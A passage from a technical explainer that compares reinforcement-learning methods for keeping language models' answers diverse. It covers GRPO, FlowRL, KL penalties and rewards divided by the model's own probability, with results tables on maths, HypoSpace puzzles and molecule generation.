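| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 63.4 | 76.4 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 76.9 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 54.5 | 73.8 |

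FlowRL had the best averages but did worse than both competing methods on AMC 2023. Its lead over GRPO at 32B may also be partly due to a weak baseline, since GRPO lowered the original model's score on another benchmark, Minerva, from 27.0 to 19.0. FlowRL's solutions scored nearly twice as high as PPO's for variety, as rated by GPT-4o-mini. *GFlowRL* (2026) describes FlowRL as hard to use at the scale of current language models and proposes a version without the additional network.

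More variety doesn't always help with mathematics. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested both directions of the KL penalty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. KL(p||p_ref) worked better than KL(p_ref||p), probably because the second "keeps entropy higher than is useful for math reasoning". Both penalties measure distance from a reference model, so the experiment doesn't test a uniform target directly.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

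The weighting that corrects a biased sampler also works when the sampler is the model itself. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the model's current probability for that answer. With k correct answers and a reward of 1 for each, the pushes on the logits become

correct answer: 1 − k p_j

incorrect answer: −k p_j

These are exactly k times the pushes from uniform-KL. A model can therefore train towards the uniform target without a list of the correct answers, as long as a program can check answers and the model sometimes produces each correct one. *MaD-RL* (2026) derives the same kind of reward directly from the KL divergence. For a known target distribution t, the reward for answer i is t_i/p_i − 1.

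Sinha and colleagues estimate the probabilities by counting how often each answer appears in a group of samples. They tested the method with the language model Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions. The table shows the percentage of the valid solutions that each trained model found with the same number of samples.

| Method | Cause-and-effect graphs | 3D block structures | Logical expressions |
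|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with divided rewards | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

FlowRL's results are close to GRPO's, as we might expect, because FlowRL's target keeps the reference model's preferences. These percentages measure how many solutions a model finds, not how often a single answer is valid.

With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps every correct answer that the reference model can produce, so Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they also argue that entropy bonuses and KL penalties can only delay the collapse. But an entropy bonus on individual steps can favour outcomes that can be reached by more routes. In one of their experiments, an agent could reach outcome A by 35 routes and outcome B by 7, with equal rewards. A uniform distribution over routes would give A a probability of 5/6. GRPO with an entropy bonus eventually chose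 A almost every time, while dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency kept the frequencies of A and B similar.

Both Sinha and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues also trained models that write chemical formulas, rewarding them for promising drug molecules. On one task, MARA raised the number of good molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, and dividing the rewards raised it from 5,695 to 7,371. These gains are not comparable, because the shared baseline, REINVENT, performed differently in the two experiments. On a harder task, it found 100 good molecules after about 1,430 evaluations in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, but did not find 100 within 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues'.

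The main weakness of dividing rewards appears when the answer set is much larger than the group of samples. If every correct answer in a group appears only once, all of them have the same estimated probability and get the same reward. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the method then behaves like ordinary GRPO. The results for the graph puzzles fit this. With groups of 4 samples, the model found 17.6% of the solutions, barely more than under GRPO. The 43.9% in the table came from groups of 16 and was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and a lower limit on the estimated probabilities. Larger groups didn't help consistently. With the same limit, the model found 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.
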